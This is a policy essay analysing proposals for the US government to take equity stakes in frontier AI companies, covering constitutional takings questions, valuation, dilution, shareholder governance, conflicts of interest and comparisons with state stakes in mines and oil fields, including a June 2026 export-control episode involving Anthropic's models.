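The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Somin (2026), a law professor, argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that shares are private property and that seizing half of them is confiscation, just as seizing half of a house would be. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, adds that calling the transfer a tax does not remove the problem. If the courts agreed, the Treasury would have to pay market value for the shares, or about $7 trillion for a $7 trillion fund.

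But every tax takes property without compensation, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that Congress may collect a tax in shares. They rely on a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed its oyster beds. The Court treated the shells as ordinary articles of commerce. Under a stock tax, shareholders don't hand over any shares, because the company issues new ones.

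The two professors concede that the outcome is uncertain. Courts have distinguished a tax, which people pay in money or interchangeable goods, from a demand for a specific asset, and no court has decided which category shares fall into. Shares in a listed company are close to cash because their owner can sell them in seconds, but this is harder to argue for shares in an unlisted company. The Sanders bill would apply to a whole class of companies, as taxes do. But it would demand shares in each particular company and put them in a fund with its own purposes, and courts have treated both features as signs of a taking.

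Opponents could also argue that the bill's stock tax is a "direct" tax, which Congress must divide among the states by population. Income taxes and excises are exempt from this rule. The bill calls the tax an excise on AI activity, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz admit that in economic effect it would probably look like a tax on property. If the Supreme Court classed it as direct, Congress could hardly collect it, because most of the companies are based in a few states.

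A mandatory public stake would almost certainly lead to a lawsuit. Elon Musk's xAI has already argued in court that even a California law requiring developers to publish information about their training data is an uncompensated taking, Lawfare reported. Chile settled the legal question for its copper mines in 1971 by amending its constitution, which is much harder to do in the United States.

### Deposits stay, companies can leave

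Parts of the AI business are as immobile as a mine. A data centre stays beside its power supply once built, and the Sanders bill would cover its owner. Shareholders in a parent company also have a claim on its profits wherever it books them, while a national profit tax may miss profits booked abroad. If a company earns 100 and books 60 in a low-tax country, its home country may be able to tax only the other 40, but a 5 percent shareholder in the parent still owns 5 percent of the whole 100. Bearer-Friend and Polcz count this among the advantages of a stock tax.

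A trained model is a set of computer files, and the people who know how to build the next one can take jobs elsewhere. Critics told The Center Square, a news service, that the U.S. Senate bill would drive AI companies offshore. The bill blocks the simplest way to leave, a takeover by a foreign company. US tax law would treat the buyer as American if the old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if the managers stayed in the United States along with a quarter of the group's staff, payroll, assets or income. The rule exempts a buyer with substantial business in its own country, and it would not cover a new company that former employees founded in London or Singapore.

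Gold left in the ground can still be mined in fifty years, but an AI model loses much of its commercial value when a better one appears. Botswana could raise its share to half after De Beers had built the Orapa mine, and then collect for decades on money already spent. A government that took half of an AI company would own half of products that soon had to be replaced, and the company would have to raise the money to replace them from investors who had just lost half of their holding. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that their tax would reduce investment, but they think the returns on AI are probably high enough to withstand it.

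### Whether AI companies earn a lasting rent

Botswana's half share in its diamond mines paid well because the mines earned a large rent, meaning a surplus beyond all costs and a normal return on capital. Some AI companies may earn one too. Anthropic's annualized sales rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to more than $47 billion in May, and few rivals can afford the computing power to compete.

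Investors have already paid for far more growth than that. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated how much OpenAI and Anthropic would have to sell in ten years to justify their spring 2026 valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion, respectively. The answer depends on the yearly return investors want and the share of sales a mature company keeps as cash after costs, tax and investment.

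| Annual sales | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| In spring 2026 | About $24 billion | Over $47 billion |
| Needed in year ten, if investors want 10% a year and the company keeps 40% of sales | $347 billion | $386 billion |
| Needed in year ten, if investors want 15% a year and the company keeps 25% of sales | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion |

On the stricter assumptions, about three quarters of each company's value comes from cash it would earn after the tenth year. The price therefore depends on a lasting surplus, and several other parties could take some of it.

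Cloud companies already take part of Anthropic's revenue. Almost half of that revenue in 2025 came through their marketplaces, which kept about 16 percent of those sales. They also sell Anthropic computing power and may develop rival models. Reuters reported that Anthropic has committed to spending at least $518 billion on infrastructure over about a decade, and that it must pay roughly four fifths of this whether or not it uses the capacity.

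Customers may also keep much of the gain. Models that anyone can download and run put pressure on prices. On the platform of the cloud company Vercel, OpenAI's volume nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but the value of that volume at list prices rose only about 15 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 helped the biotechnology company Ginkgo cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent. Ginkgo sells the resulting product, and the public does not know whether OpenAI receives any of the income. OpenAI's proposed fund could capture some of these gains because it would also hold shares in firms that use AI.

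Lower prices benefit the public but leave little profit for a public shareholder. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) models the US economy and finds that more competition among AI companies shrinks the profits a government can share out. If the public captures about 15 percent of those profits, AI must become five to seven times as productive as today's automation on the tasks it can do to fund transfers of 11 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of a basic income. If the public captures a third, about 3.2 times is enough. Going from a third to full nationalisation lowers that requirement by less than going from 15 percent to a third. The model treats taxes and dividends alike, so it supports a larger public share of profits without favouring ownership over taxation.

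### Valuing an AI company

Norway can value its state oil fields only within a wide range, even though it has measured its reserves and oil has a world price. A listed AI company would have a market price every trading day, which few state mining stakes have. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock listing in June 2026. By October, Peterson notes, Reuters was reporting that Anthropic could be valued above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was negotiating a private investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At OpenAI's new valuation, 5 percent of the company would be worth about $70 billion, compared with $43 billion in March.

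A market price is still a forecast. If OpenAI's sales reach $347 billion in ten years, Peterson's formula gives a value today of $852 billion on the generous assumptions in the table and about $235 billion on the strict ones. With the same sales, a 5 percent stake would be worth about $43 billion or $12 billion.

Private funding rounds also tend to overstate a company's value. New investors often buy preferred shares, which carry protections that ordinary shares lack, and the headline valuation applies the preferred price to every share. Some of these investors also sell the company computing power, so they can profit even if the shares do poorly. The Sanders bill would let the Treasury value unlisted shares at their latest transaction price, and the fund would pay out 5 percent of its total value each year. For half of OpenAI at the March price, that comes to $21 billion a year, almost as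 much as the company was selling per year at the time.

AI inside a conglomerate is harder to value. Google's parent, Alphabet, uses its Gemini models in search, advertising and cloud services, and outsiders cannot tell how much of its profit comes from them. The bill's definition covers Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Sanders estimates the fund at $7 trillion, while the Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* values a half stake in the seven largest AI companies at about $2.5 trillion.

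A government could instead take shares in a separate AI subsidiary, but the subsidiary's main customer would also be an owner, as with Botswana's diamonds. If the models add $10 billion a year to the parent's profit and the parent pays the subsidiary only $2 billion for them, a public holder of half the subsidiary loses $4 billion a year compared with a price of $10 billion. Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn of this kind of manipulation because such a subsidiary has no outside shareholders to object.

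A company may also keep its best model for internal use, for instance to write code or design the next model. That model has no customers and therefore no price, so a royalty on sales would raise nothing from it. A shareholder in the whole company would still gain as the company became more valuable.

### How profit could bypass a public shareholder

Foreign parent companies have used loans, management fees and underpriced sales to sister companies to move profits out of African mines, leaving little or nothing for dividends. If Alphabet put Gemini in a subsidiary, it could use all three methods. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent that lends to them, but some of their shareholders are also their business partners. OpenAI must pay Microsoft, a large shareholder, part of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. It has also reportedly promised investors in the OpenAI Deployment Company, a majority-owned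 subsidiary, a minimum return of 17.5 percent. These payments come before anything OpenAI's ordinary shareholders receive.

The larger danger is that the companies will reinvest their money instead of paying it out. Technology companies pay few dividends, and Cameron calculates that Sanders's 5 percent payout is about ten times what their shares usually yield in cash. OpenAI reportedly expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in from 2026 to 2030. The tax scholar Avi-Yonah points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026) that without dividends the government would have to sell shares to raise money and might eventually have none left. Collecting new shares every year would avoid this but could wipe out the private owners' stakes.

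Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a fund with half of a company could sell shares regularly without losing its influence, and for a while it could. If it sold 5 percent of its remaining holding each year, it would still own about 30 percent of the company after ten years. It would then be a powerful shareholder but could no longer block an ordinary vote alone.

A stock listing would make overcharging harder. A listed company publishes audited accounts and discloses its dealings with large shareholders, and pension funds that own shares lose money alongside the state if insiders take too much. The state could also sell its shares easily, which African governments have struggled to do with stakes in mines. But a listed company does not have to pay dividends. Companies often return cash by buying back their own shares instead, and only the shareholders who sell receive any.

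### A 5 percent stake after three share issues

If the public holds 5 percent of a company, and the company issues new shares that make up 10 percent of the new total, the public's stake falls to 4.5 percent. A second such issue reduces it to 4.05 percent, and a third to about 3.6 percent.

If the new investors pay a fair price, the stake is still worth $50 billion, because the three share issues bring $372 billion into the company. Anthropic raised money three times between September 2025 and May 2026. If it sold only new shares, a 5 percent stake would have shrunk to about 4 percent, but its value would have risen from $8.5 billion to $38.5 billion. Dilution costs the public money when a company issues shares for less than they are worth, for instance to insiders.

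Protection against dilution would keep the stake at 5 percent, worth $69 billion after the three issues. The extra $19 billion would come from the other owners. A right to buy shares later needs protection too. Codelco held an option to buy shares in a company when Anglo American sold part of that company.

Royalties and profit taxes do not depend on how many shares a company issues. The table compares four public claims on a company that later has sales of $400 billion and a profit of $100 billion. (All the figures are invented, and the royalty row ignores the fact that a royalty would reduce taxable profit.)

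| Public claim, in billions of dollars a year | Company pays a quarter of its after-tax profit in dividends | Company pays no dividend | Company spends the $100 billion on training a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake diluted to 3.6% | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Protected 5% stake | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Royalty of 1% of sales | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Profit tax of 21% | 21 | 21 | 0 |

The royalty provides the steadiest revenue, but customers may pay part of it through higher prices. The profit tax raises the most as long as there is a taxable profit. Avi-Yonah cites the economist Dean Baker's argument that this tax already makes the government a 21 percent partner, because a company's losses reduce its later tax bills. Even if the company paid out all of its after-tax profit, a protected 5 percent stake would bring in only about $4 billion, as much as raising the tax rate from 21 to 25 percent. A 50 percent stake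 would raise as much as a tax rate of about 60 percent.

Shares do better than the profit tax only in the last column, where they gain value if the new model succeeds. Bearer-Friend and Polcz see the public's shares as insurance. If AI replaced many workers, the state would collect less tax on wages while its AI shares gained value. The insurance works only if the profits from AI go to companies in which the state has shares.

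A stake would also expose the state to a crash in AI shares. The Congressional Research Service compares the AI boom with the railway and dot-com booms, and reports that a handful of technology companies heavily involved in AI make up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Americans' pensions and the government's revenue from capital gains taxes already depend on those shares, so a stake would add to the risk. Norway's oil fund instead spreads risk by using income from one industry to buy shares in thousands of companies abroad.

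### Countries that use AI but own none of it

Sanders's fund would pay Americans, and OpenAI's reported offer was to the US government. Countries whose people use AI but whose governments own none of the companies would receive nothing from either. If the public's claim comes from the writing of all humanity, an Indian novelist's claim is as good as an American's. Of the proposals so far, only the Windfall Clause of O'Keefe and colleagues would send money to humanity at large, and it depends on companies volunteering.

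Countries without oil have long raised money from it by taxing petrol sales. A government with no frontier AI company of its own could likewise tax AI services sold to its residents, as several European countries already tax some digital services. Such a tax would not depend on where a company books its profit, though local customers would probably pay part of it. A government could also buy shares in the listed companies, but at the market price it would earn only what any other investor does.

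## Whether a government shareholder would restrain AI companies

A tax on AI services would raise money without giving a government any say in how the companies behave. Senator Sanders wants both, and wrote in The New York Times that voting shares and board seats would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens". The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, quotes him in its essay *AI* and replies that government directors would protect established companies and slow innovation. Other critics fear that, to protect the value of its shares, a government would stop restraining the companies.

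### What a small shareholder can decide

Minority state shareholders in mining have often had little more say than a regulator, so NRGI advises governments to negotiate an active role and full access to information. The size of the stake matters too. Muyangwa, the head of Zambia's state mining investor, says that "being a significant minority gives you more say" (*Zambia state investment firm keen to boost stakes in mines, CEO says*). The company has raised its share of one copper mine from 20 to 30 percent and is raising its share of another from 20 to 25 percent.

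Even a large shareholder does not vote on the decisions that matter most for safety, and OpenAI reportedly offered Washington only 5 percent. Shareholders usually elect directors and approve mergers, while managers, supervised by the board, decide how long to test a model, when to release it and who may use it. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors, so ordinary votes would not win the government a board seat.

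A shareholders' agreement can give a small shareholder more power than its votes do. In mining, such agreements often set special approval thresholds for large loans, contracts with affiliated companies and investments above a certain size, according to the World Bank's toolkit for AMLA, an atlas of African mining laws. An agreement with an AI company could require the government's consent to release a model that has failed a safety test. It could also give the government the right to see test results and reports of security breaches. Information about models that a company uses only internally would be especially valuable, because customers don't see them.

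The World Bank also warns that if the government's director reports back to the regulator, the other directors may stop speaking frankly in board meetings. A law requiring every developer to send its test results to a regulator would avoid this problem and would also cover companies in which the government owns no shares.

The US government's existing deals suggest that the terms of a stake matter more than its size, since its single golden share in US Steel has given it more power than its 9.9 percent stake in Intel. A government that wants a say in AI could therefore ask for a veto without taking a share of the profits.

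### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government has already restricted an AI company without owning shares in it. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government previews of the most capable models before release and ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff.

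Anthropic switched off two models for every customer to be sure of complying with a US government directive, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and it replied that the method had exposed only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, which other public models could also find. The company argued that if the government recalled models for such reasons, no developer could release anything new. It still supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

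The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then the government had also put pressure on OpenAI. At officials' request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given them. The administration approved a broad launch in early July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

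A 5 percent shareholder could not have made Anthropic withdraw a product within hours, as the June order did. But the episode is poor evidence of good regulation. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models, PYMNTS reported. The Defense Department had also been fighting Anthropic in court since the winter over the department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", and outsiders cannot tell how much of the order came from security concerns and how much from that dispute. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

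It is also unknown whether the government would have acted differently as a shareholder. A short withdrawal would have cost it very little. Anthropic's sales were running at about $47 billion a year. If the two models brought in a third of that, 18 days offline cost the company roughly $770 million in sales, and a 5 percent shareholder's portion would have been less than $40 million. A longer delay that made investors doubt the company's future would cost a shareholder much more.

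### What a long delay would cost the government

In *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, Axios calculates that a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion AI company would be worth $60 billion, and concludes that the government would have a financial reason to help such companies grow. In the newsletter essay *The Shareholder's Brake*, Scenarica imagines a safety agency that cuts a company's value by a tenth by holding back a model for six months. A $3 trillion company would lose $300 billion in value, and the government's 2 percent stake would lose $6 billion.

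The government would lose far more than that in tax. A company's market value reflects the profit that investors expect after tax. If the value falls by $300 billion, investors expect about $380 billion less profit before tax, and at the US rate of 21 percent the Treasury loses about $80 billion of revenue, spread over many years. (This assumes that the company pays the full rate on all its profit, and that no rival picks up the lost business.)

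| Public claim on the company | Government's loss if its value falls from $3 trillion to $2.7 trillion |
|---|---|
| Profit tax alone | About $80 billion |
| Profit tax and a 2% stake | About $86 billion |
| Profit tax and a 5% stake | About $95 billion |
| Profit tax and a 50% stake | About $230 billion |

A small stake therefore adds little to the financial interest the government already has. The half share in the Sanders bill would nearly triple that interest, so the worry about a compromised regulator applies much more to his plan than to OpenAI's offer.

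The $6 billion is also less than the federal government spends in eight hours, but even a small loss can influence a decision. The share price would fall on the day of the announcement, and everyone could see which agency had caused it, whereas the lost tax would be spread over a decade as slightly lower receipts that nobody would trace to one delayed model. Scenarica points out that a fund manager who objected to the delay would be doing their job, which is to protect the fund's value. If the fund paid citizens a dividend, they would notice the loss too. A lasting 10% fall in the value of Sanders's fund would reduce a $1,000 payment to $900.

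Unlike other shareholders, a government also bears the harm that a company's product does. A private investor in an AI company can lose at most the price of the shares. If criminals used a model to shut down hospitals, the government would pay for the emergency, collect less tax from the businesses affected and face angry voters. That should make it the most cautious shareholder, but the gain from a release shows up in the share price at once, while the harm is uncertain, may come under another president and may fall on people abroad.

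Scenarica argues that oil differs from AI because the owner and the regulator of an oil field both want it to be productive. Norway's unlawful approval of three fields that it partly owned contradicts this. But Norway taxes oil heavily, so it would have had nearly the same reason to approve the fields if it had owned none of them. Similarly, a US government that funded a basic income with taxes on AI would hesitate to slow the industry down, whether or not it held shares. Limiting how much of the budget depends on AI would protect the regulator's independence more than refusing a small stake would.

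Ownership does add a separate bias when the government holds shares in some companies and not in others. If a company's model is delayed and its customers move to a competitor, the Treasury collects tax from the competitor instead, but a shareholder in the first company loses. The government's behaviour towards Intel suggests this bias matters. After the government bought shares in Intel, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telephoned technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Patterson and Mallaby recount this from a New York Times report in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. But Washington wanted a strong American chip maker before it bought the shares, so Lutnick might have made the calls anyway.

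Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, expects a government that owns part of an AI company to be less willing to investigate it, hold it liable for harm or break it up. Altman's idea that every leading developer give 5 percent would remove the government's reason to favour one of them over another, but not its reason to protect them all against newcomers. Scenarica goes further and calls such a fund a membership fee that only large companies can afford. This claim is weaker, since giving up 5 percent costs the owners of a small company the same proportion as the owners of a large one.

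### Contracts, licences and approvals as currency

Nigeria's state oil company could withhold billions because it sold the state's oil and received the money itself. Stealing from a fund that holds AI shares would be harder, because the fund would have no cargoes to sell, and its dividends and share sales would leave records at the companies and the stock exchange. The greater danger is corruption in officials' decisions about AI companies, because those decisions are worth a lot of money to the companies.

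NRGI (2015) reports that officials in many countries have used state companies to steer valuable contracts towards their own interests. The US government buys AI systems for its offices and armed forces, and it could favour a supplier whose shares it owns. Mallaby suspects that OpenAI offered a 5 percent stake partly in the hope of receiving the kind of help Intel got. The American Action Forum adds that private businesses might also choose an AI supplier for its connections to the White House.

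Nvidia and AMD agreed to give up 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licences, according to American Companies, a business website. An export licence should depend on whether the sale endangers national security. The payment is not a bribe, because the money is for the Treasury, but it gives officials a reason to approve a sale that they would otherwise refuse.

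Approval to release a model may be the most valuable favour a government can grant an AI company. If a new model would bring in $15 billion a year, each month of delay costs its developer more than $1 billion in sales. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which he or his family had invested. Under its unpublished rules, the administration could also do this in secret. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, had already cautioned in May against "holding frontier models hostage for political concessions".

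Nigeria's OPL 245 scandal grew out of officials' discretion over who received an oil licence. Officials who approve AI models would have similar discretion. A mining or oil company needs a licence once in several decades, while an AI developer may need approval for several models a year, so officials would have many more chances to ask for favours in return. Once the developer is listed, officials who know of an approval before the public does could also profit by trading its shares.

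Tom's Hardware observed that OpenAI's offer became public days after the government had delayed GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the offer a "political move" to win favour with the administration. OpenAI had first raised the idea with the White House more than a year earlier, so the delay cannot have prompted it, and nobody has produced evidence of a bargain. However, if the government accepted the shares while it was still deciding on releases, outsiders could not tell whether a later approval rested on the model's safety. Corrupt officials can demand bribes without a public stake, but a stake gives a company a lawful way to hand the government something worth billions while awaiting its decision.

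The way the US government holds its current shares makes abuse harder to detect. Patterson and Mallaby cite a count of 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion since Trump returned to office. The Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and a development finance agency made these investments separately. No single law authorises the portfolio, and no single body is accountable for it. A bill in the House of Representatives would create a legal framework, and the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the Intel stake argue that the government needed Congress's permission to buy it.

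### Safeguards and what they give up

Kalash proposes that a separate public fund hold any AI shares, outside the control of any department that regulates, buys or uses AI. The fund's votes would be limited or suspended, and any directors it appointed would be independent and consider only the financial return. Published accounts and a fixed payout rule, which Norway uses for its oil fund, would protect the money, though all these measures have drawbacks.

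| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What the public gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A holder separate from regulators and buyers | Officials judging a model while they manage shares in its maker | The regulator's access to what a shareholder learns |
| Published accounts | Hidden share sales and missing dividends | Some confidential information, which companies may withhold from a holder that publishes |
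| A fixed payout rule | Extra payments before an election | Freedom to spend more in a crisis |
| Shares without votes | Political pressure on a company's products and staff | A say in the company's decisions |

A fixed payout rule would also be hard to keep if the companies paid no dividends. Even if one body held the shares and another regulated the companies, Congress and the president would still have a financial interest in the fund's growth because they spend its payouts.

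The hardest choice is whether the government's shares should carry votes. Sanders wants directors who put public safety ahead of profit. Kalash wants the government to be a passive owner, because a government that can direct a company towards safety can also direct its models' output on politics. A compromise would be for the government to hold shares without votes, and for the law to give a regulator a narrow power, such as a right to block a model that fails a specified test. The shares would then serve only to raise money.

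None of the measures in the table would stop officials from trading approvals for favours. To prevent this, the Center for American Progress proposes that any restriction on a model must be disclosed and be subject to court review and override by Congress. Kalash adds open tenders for government contracts and a rule that public ownership never exempts a company from competition, liability or safety law. Disclosure and court review take time, which an agency may not have if attackers are already using a model, and a detailed public explanation could teach others how to misuse the model. A law could let the agency act at once and require it to justify the order to a judge within days.

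### Why a delay costs an AI company more than a mine

A government that delays production at an oil field still has the oil. Suppose a field would earn $20 billion, and the owners start production six months late. If prices stay the same and money earns 5 percent a year, the delay costs them about $0.5 billion. Now suppose an AI model would earn $20 billion, spread evenly over two years, before a rival's better model replaces it. If the developer releases the model six months late and the rival stays on schedule, the developer loses a quarter of the income, or $5 billion. This loss is ten times as large because the developer can't earn the missed income later.

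The finding that state oil companies extract more slowly than private ones is weak evidence about AI companies, because a public shareholder in a single AI company would have no reserve to save for later and a strong reason to want each model released quickly.

A government that owned part of every leading American AI company would have less reason to race than a shareholder in only one. Suppose a delay costs one company $300 billion in value and its rivals gain $200 billion. A government with 5 percent of that company alone would lose $15 billion, while a government with 5 percent of all of them would lose $5 billion. A government with shares in all of them would also gain if the companies spent less on rival models that do much the same thing, and if they charged higher prices. Oil exporters and De Beers restrained supply for similar reasons when they controlled enough of the market.

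The American Action Forum objects that government directors on the boards of rival companies could steer the whole industry and weaken competition. People who fear a reckless AI race might welcome that influence. But US competition law forbids one person from being a director of two competing companies, and the Sanders bill bars the fund from using its votes to coordinate competitors, which is the only use of its shares that could slow all the companies together.

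Even a common owner of every American developer would have competitors abroad. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, note that oil production is tied to where the oil is, while companies present AI as something any country can develop at home. An oil state that limits its output may raise the price of what it sells later, but a country that limits its AI companies may only send their customers to foreign ones. The intelligence firm Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the June restrictions could give Chinese developers a victory.

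Fear of falling behind also encourages overspending, the risk that Manley and Heller saw in state oil companies. AI companies may spend too much on data centres and training runs. A government with free shares protected from dilution would have little reason to object when new investors paid, although its shares would probably lose value if the spending failed.

In June 2026 the US government held back two leading American AI companies despite the competition with China, but both delays lasted less than three weeks. Concern about China may be one reason they were so short, and the government would feel that pressure whether or not it owned shares.
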